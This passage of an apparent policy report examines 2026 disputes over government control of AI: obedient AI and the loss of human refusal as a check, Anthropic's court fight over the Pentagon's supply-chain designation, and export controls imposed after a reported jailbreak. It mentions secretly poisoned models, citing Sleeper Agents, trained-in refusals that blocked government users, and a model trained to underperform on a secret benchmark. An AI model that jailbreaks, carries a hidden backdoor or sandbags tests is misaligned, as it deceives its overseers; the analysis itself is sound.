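Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. In his lecture, Rozenshtein had cited the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, which reportedly used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email. He admitted to Goldsmith that he did not know how far this had gone. But AI is spreading through the agencies. The government listed 3,611 uses in April 2026, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). Those figures measure how widely agencies use AI, but they are little evidence of whether it follows the president's preferences.

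O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, add that obedient AI would remove two checks, because it would neither resist an unlawful order nor tell anyone about it. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the system spoke up, so officials with something to hide would have a reason to give the work to AI.

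### How often refusal has worked

Nobody knows how often officials have refused improper orders, because many refusals, and probably most acts of compliance, stay private. The known cases had very different results:

| Year | Refusal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Treasury and tax chiefs would not audit people on Richard Nixon's list of enemies | They kept the list from being used for audits |
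| 1973 | The US attorney general and his deputy would not dismiss the Watergate prosecutor | The next official in line dismissed him that evening, but public anger forced Nixon to accept a new one |
| 1989 | General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing | Other officers led the army in, and it killed hundreds of people or more |
| 1991 | Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building | The coup collapsed within three days |
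| 2004 | Justice Department and FBI leaders threatened to resign over warrantless surveillance | George W. Bush changed part of the programme, which stayed secret |
| 2024 | South Korean soldiers held back from using force at the National Assembly | Members voted to end martial law |

Nixon could have dismissed both officials who ignored his list. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) attributes their refusal to a sense of duty to the law and the tax agency's strong tradition of independence, which it says the unitary executive theory is now eroding.

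Refusal seems to work best when an order needs many people or when the public finds out. Nixon needed only one willing official to dismiss the prosecutor and found him within hours, but the Soviet plotters could not replace their special forces overnight. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempted coups, of which 230 failed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers who abandon a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, so they are not always acting on principle.

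The more people an illegal order requires, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance is about 86 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real soldiers influence one another and one refusal may not stop anything. But they suggest that AI could remove most of this check without replacing every official.

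Officials have also often failed to refuse when refusal was most needed. They carried out the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942, the plutonium injections and the CIA's interrogations, usually with a legal or medical opinion to reassure them. An AI system that obeyed every order would have done no worse in those cases.

### Are the refusers accountable?

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why presidential control through AI would be undemocratic, since voters elect the president and nobody elects the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein replied that a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may express what the public wants better than one person can. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* sets out an argument like the one in Goldsmith's question, that if the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, voters can punish the president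 for what those agencies do.

The history of the security agencies gives some reason to take Goldsmith's question seriously. The FBI had a lot of independence when it tried to disrupt lawful political groups, and Michael Glennon blamed entrenched security officials for keeping Bush's policies in place under Barack Obama. Officials who delay a lawful policy because they dislike it are overruling the voters, usually without telling them.

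Refusing an illegal order is different, because the official is upholding a law that an elected legislature passed. Officials are also easier to hold to account for open refusal than for quiet delay. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded officers at the Pentagon's command centre that the procedure for a nuclear launch included him. He had no power to block a launch, and critics accused him of interfering with civilian control. Senators questioned him about it in public that September, but only because someone had told journalists, who revealed the episode.

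### Training AI to follow the law

The most direct remedy is to train government AI to refuse illegal orders, as companies already train models to refuse some requests. O'Keefe and his co-authors also ask whether such systems could obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress.

Relying on a model to refuse illegal orders could be better than relying on people in some respects. Testers can give a model a thousand illegal orders before an agency uses it and publish how many it refused, which nobody can do with a general. A model also doesn't risk losing a pension by refusing. But copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake, whereas officials will read a doubtful order in different ways, and a few may notice what the rest have missed.

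A harder question is whose reading of the law the model should follow. In 2002 the Justice Department's official view was that the CIA's interrogation methods were legal. A model trained to accept the department's opinions would have approved waterboarding, as would most officials who relied on them. A model trained to reach its own conclusions might have refused, but then the company that trained it would in effect have decided what an elected government could do. Waiting for a court to rule would avoid both problems but would often take too long, and many secret programmes never reach a court.

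Whoever can retrain an AI model can also remove its refusal to carry out illegal orders. A president who wants a general to break the law has to persuade or replace them, and the successor may refuse too. Changing a model might take only a few engineers and leave no visible sign. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a model built around the Oval Office to affect government records as well as decisions. A log of every change to such a model would help, if inspectors outside the president's control could read it.

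Law-following AI would therefore move much of the check from the people who carry out orders to the people who write and test the model's rules. That check could still be democratic if Congress decided which orders a model must refuse, had an independent body test it, and required its approval for any change. Rozenshtein expects presidents to veto such limits or interpret them narrowly. Without limits from Congress, the company that trains the model or the administration that buys it would choose which orders it refuses. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after failing to agree on which of them should decide.

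## 2026: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in two courts

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks and attacks targets without a human. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, meaning that someone could use its product to sabotage or disrupt government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could exclude Claude.

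### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used the model nor enforce the limits by technical means.

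In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to attack targets on its own, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could turn millions of these records into profiles that analysts would never have time to compile.

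Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear whether the act could force a company to sell a product on terms it has never offered, or to retrain a model. Neither court had to decide that question, because the Pentagon chose the designation instead. The Pentagon's two threats were also hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic implied that it was a danger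 to national security, while invoking the act implied that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation, barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and said the decision was final. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude. Claude was reportedly part of the Maven system when the war with Iran began on 28 February.

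On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March.

### The two supply chain statutes

Congress passed the older statute, now section 3252 of the military code, after senators warned in 2010 that a global computer industry left the Pentagon open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which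 less intrusive measures he considered, but the statute does not require him to warn the supplier.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires the same two findings but defines the risk more broadly. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that this definition covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. An agency must normally notify the supplier and consider its reply before excluding it. The head of the agency can delay the notice by determining that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then give it as soon as practicable.

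A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act, and can do so only in the federal appeals court in Washington. Using a single court prevents conflicting orders about the same product. But no trial judge examines the evidence first, and a supplier who loses before three judges can seek review only from the full court or the Supreme Court.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
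|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Record | The Pentagon's file, in which Michael's memorandum was the only analysis, and sworn statements | The Pentagon's file, Anthropic's later objections and Hegseth's refusal in June to reconsider |
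| Standard of review | Deference on security, but the government had to prove it would have acted without the criticism | "More deference" on national security assessments |
| Result | Retaliation, denial of due process and breaches of the statute; separation of powers claim rejected | Exclusion upheld on every ground |

### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked all three measures in March and issued a final ruling for Anthropic in August. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any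 other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed them even without the speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated this as direct evidence of the motive. She also relied on timing, since the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei's statement. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the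 president would violate the First Amendment.

Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a warning and a chance to reply before the designation, even though section 3252 did not. She relied on a ruling that the appeals court in Washington had made nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That ruling requires the government to hear from a company first unless it can show a particular need for speed.

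In Lin's view, the designation also violated the statute, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage and nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered a milder measure. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

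Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Relying on the test from the 1952 steel seizure case, it argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She still stopped agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation, but the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another company.

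### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the hearing in May, however, Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

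Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Both judges can be right about how Claude works, because the two disputed limits were promises in a contract, while other limits are trained into the model.

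The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this dispute to press reports about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude, and Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. According to Lin, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

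The majority read the statute using ordinary dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither word requires a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a supply chain risk even if it meant well. Anthropic could not change an installed model, but the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

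Henderson thought the statute was aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She based this on the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", and on the law's history in Congress. In her view, the majority had treated a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms as a threat to national security. CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern.

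The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after the exclusion instead of before, because it had to act quickly. The majority considered any mistake about notice under the 2018 act harmless, because Anthropic had since sent its objections and Hegseth had rejected them.

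### Law or deference?

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin applied a definition that required an adversary, while Katsas applied one that covered anyone. He had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the older law. Henderson also dissented on legal grounds, reading the same words as her colleagues but reaching the opposite result. The majority is right that "any person" covers more than "adversary". Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, which suggests the others do not require malice.

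But the majority's reading would cover almost every software company, because nearly all control what their products do and limit how customers may use them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements describe different threats from the one the majority drew from a dictionary definition.

Both statutes require the same finding about less intrusive measures, so deference explains more of the courts' disagreement on that point. Lin inferred that Hegseth had merely recited the required wording. The majority accepted that he had preferred a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a sensible reason, but Lin had found no sign of it in the Pentagon's papers from March.

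The courts also applied the same constitutional right to a hearing. Lin saw no urgency, because the Pentagon decided when to install a new version of Claude and could wait for Anthropic's answer. The majority accepted the claim of urgency and thought an earlier hearing would not have helped, because Anthropic failed to change Hegseth's mind in June. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final in February, so he was unlikely to reverse it in June.

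The different results on retaliation are harder to classify. Lin had more evidence of a motive to punish because she was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which attacked the company's ideology, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act. But both courts considered Michael's reasons for the exclusion, and the appeals court majority was more willing than Lin to believe that he was worried about the contract rather than the criticism.

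The majority's broad definition and its deference reinforce each other. If the definition covers almost any supplier, the main limits left are the requirements that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be enough. The majority largely deferred to Hegseth on both, much as the Supreme Court had deferred to the Navy on a labourer's security clearance in *Egan*.

AI also makes such a judgement difficult for a court to test. The Pentagon's fear of a hidden flaw had some basis in *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Anthropic's own researchers. But the same fear applied equally to every other company's models, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

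### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

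The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other agencies could still use the model, and contractors could use it in their other business. MeriTalk had described this arrangement in April, when the two courts first disagreed.

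### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute was the only group to file a brief on the government's side in the appeals court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight a war. A supplier that can withhold a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael recalled Anthropic saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. If he is right, a commander under attack might have had to wait for approval from an executive whom voters cannot remove.

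Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's right to decide was a good reason to refuse his terms and buy elsewhere, but not to forbid a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. Punishing Anthropic for refusing also puts pressure on its replacement, which Henderson warned would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

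The argument on Anthropic's side is that a president's preference does not become law just because Congress has set no limit. Under "any lawful use" terms, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in secret, as they did with wiretapping and waterboarding after 2001. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Where no statute applies, the phrase can therefore mean any use the executive wants, and a company is entitled to refuse to sell on those terms.

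A company's refusal is still a weak form of democratic control. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, and its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Nobody elected Amodei, and his successor could drop the remaining limits. But because he refused publicly, voters learned that the Pentagon would not accept a contractual ban on either use. They could then ask their representatives whether the law should ban them.

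### What Congress did

Section 3252 gave Congress a chance to question the designation. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but none included the discussion of less intrusive measures that the law required. In Bovens's terms, the committees received a notice without a justification, and they did not ask for one. The government argued that the omission had therefore made no difference, but Lin replied that the committees' silence did not show what they would have done if Hegseth had briefed them properly. The case was unusually easy to examine, because the government filed its whole record for the California suit in public, whereas its export controls on Anthropic's models were largely out of view.

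Congress had not settled the underlying questions either. When the dispute began, no statute banned lethal autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a court's permission to collect, but the Senate never voted on it.

A statute against either use would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and "any lawful use" would then exclude that use. Congress could also expressly permit both uses. Anthropic could still refuse to sell, but it could no longer say that elected legislators had left the question open. Lin could enforce the conditions that Congress had written into section 3252, but neither court could impose limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons that Congress had never passed.

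## 2026: undisclosed control over the release of AI models

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic as a supplier, but it could not stop the company from selling Claude to others. In June 2026 other parts of the government began to influence which AI models the public could use. President Donald Trump set up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models, and ten days later his commerce secretary used export control law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. In December reporters revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked companies to pause research on breaking codes. Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release an AI model.

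### Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, to that announcement. The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

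The order gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark, or test, of a model's abilities in cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model did. Unlike the definition of Restricted Data, which Congress wrote into a public statute, the definition of a covered model depends on a test that the public cannot read.

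Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that takes part can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company can work with officials to choose these partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

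Trump's order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later clause adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be a target for hackers.

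Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary. A company can refuse to hand over a model but not the label, which comes from "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The label alone imposes no duty, so his objection matters mainly if officials use the label to justify another measure. The government had such a measure under export control law.

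### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model with added safeguards against hacking. It kept Mythos 5 for a smaller group of users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

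This was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it that evening and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

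Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before, according to the Miami Herald. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to the citizens of every foreign country, a use that Mayer Brown called "without precedent".

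The letter did not restrict American citizens, but they lost access too. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If access to Fable was an export, a French student in Boston who used it had caused an export to France. Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, and it had no reliable way to check. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The ban also covered the company's foreign employees, although Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that some of them might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

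### Is using a model an export?

Export controls can clearly cover a model's weights, but people who use Fable over the internet never receive the weights. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that letting someone use software remotely, without giving them the technology or source code, was not an export.

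The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. The government would probably reply that rivals can train their own models on the model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs.

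Rozenshtein suggested that the government could also argue that a model's instructions for building a hacking tool count as technology, since the regulations define the term to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. That argument would justify controlling particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

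In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department did not already have this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about whether a power exists. But the department itself issued the earlier opinions and the 2016 rule, and a judge would probably have wanted to know why it had changed its position.

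### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he said the company refused.

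Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It believed the tester had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It had tested the safeguards for weeks with the American and British governments and outside groups, for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

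Anthropic and the administration both had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was losing sales, and it admitted that someone would probably find a broader jailbreak eventually. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. Amazon therefore had little obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's product. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain designation, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

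The disagreement was largely technical, and an independent laboratory could have settled it by trying the same technique on Fable and on rival models and comparing the severity of the flaws each model found. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government makes "its own independent assessments" of advanced models, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the government did not publish an assessment that would let outsiders choose between the two accounts.

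### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu wrote to Lutnick. Lieu also sponsors the bill to restrict nuclear first strikes. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains their twelve questions. They asked what evidence showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked about a provision of the 2018 act that requires agencies to consult each other and notify the public before the government identifies an emerging technology. If the department had skipped that process, they wanted to know on what authority. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

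Kessler answered some of this at a budget hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that no other agency had formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said that is-informed letters do not need to go through that process. Oddly, four departments may review a company's request to sell to one foreign customer, while an order that withdrew two models worldwide needed only one department.

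Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the decision had followed a complaint from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the department was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

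In Bovens's terms, the committee got information and part of a justification, but only after the controls had ended. The hearing was about the department's budget, which gave members some leverage because the bureau wanted its enforcement funding raised from $122 million to $301 million.

### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he exempted a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. They could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's view of the risks "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export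 restrictions*. Fable returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

The letter was unusually hard to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court whether it was arbitrary or lacked evidence, but the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the export control statute from the act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. A challenger can still argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify a ban, and the exemption makes that kind of question the hardest to raise. There is an exception for civil penalties, for which the company gets a hearing, but to use it Anthropic would have had to disobey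 the letter first and risk prosecution.

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the export control act. Legion also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers.

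Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, commented in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit had raised wider questions about the government's authority, but no judge answered them. The importers who defeated Trump's tariffs in February had also lost money and argued about the wording of a statute, but the tariffs lasted long enough for the Supreme Court to rule, while the controls on Fable lasted only eighteen days. An official who withdraws an order that quickly may avoid a ruling against it and can issue a similar one later.

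### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody published

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. The company said it had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Fortune (2026) described the partners as government-approved, which suggests more official control than OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

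The delay was only twelve days, and OpenAI told the public about it. But a request is even harder to challenge than an export control. The government had not required OpenAI to do anything, so there was no decision for a court to review, and Trump's order on AI gave the company no rights to enforce. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies had now seen the "tools at our disposal" and knew that the bureau could use export controls to restrict their models if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme.

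The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of the things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the release. Several senators had written to the administration asking for details.

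There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hacker could learn which attacks the NSA fears most. Neither concern applies to the framework's procedure. An enemy would learn very little from a company's right to a reply, the time officials have to decide or the method of choosing partners.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

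In late 2026 the NSA's involvement with AI companies expanded from models nearing release to research inside the companies' laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications by relying on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time, and the flaws lay in this underlying mathematics. They did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

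On 2 December, three days before that statement, the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to the newer standards immediately. The New York Times then reported that the agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a republished Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, reports that the agency also asked Google. According to those sources, Anthropic had held back such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November.

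The sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. People doing sensitive work on cryptography in the AI industry would need a government security clearance, and the NSA would see any significant finding on code-breaking first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. If they took effect, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption. One source said that some foreign cryptographers feared the government might classify their work and then forbid them to read it. Atomic secrecy rules can also bar researchers from reading their own work, but those rules are based on a law that Congress passed.

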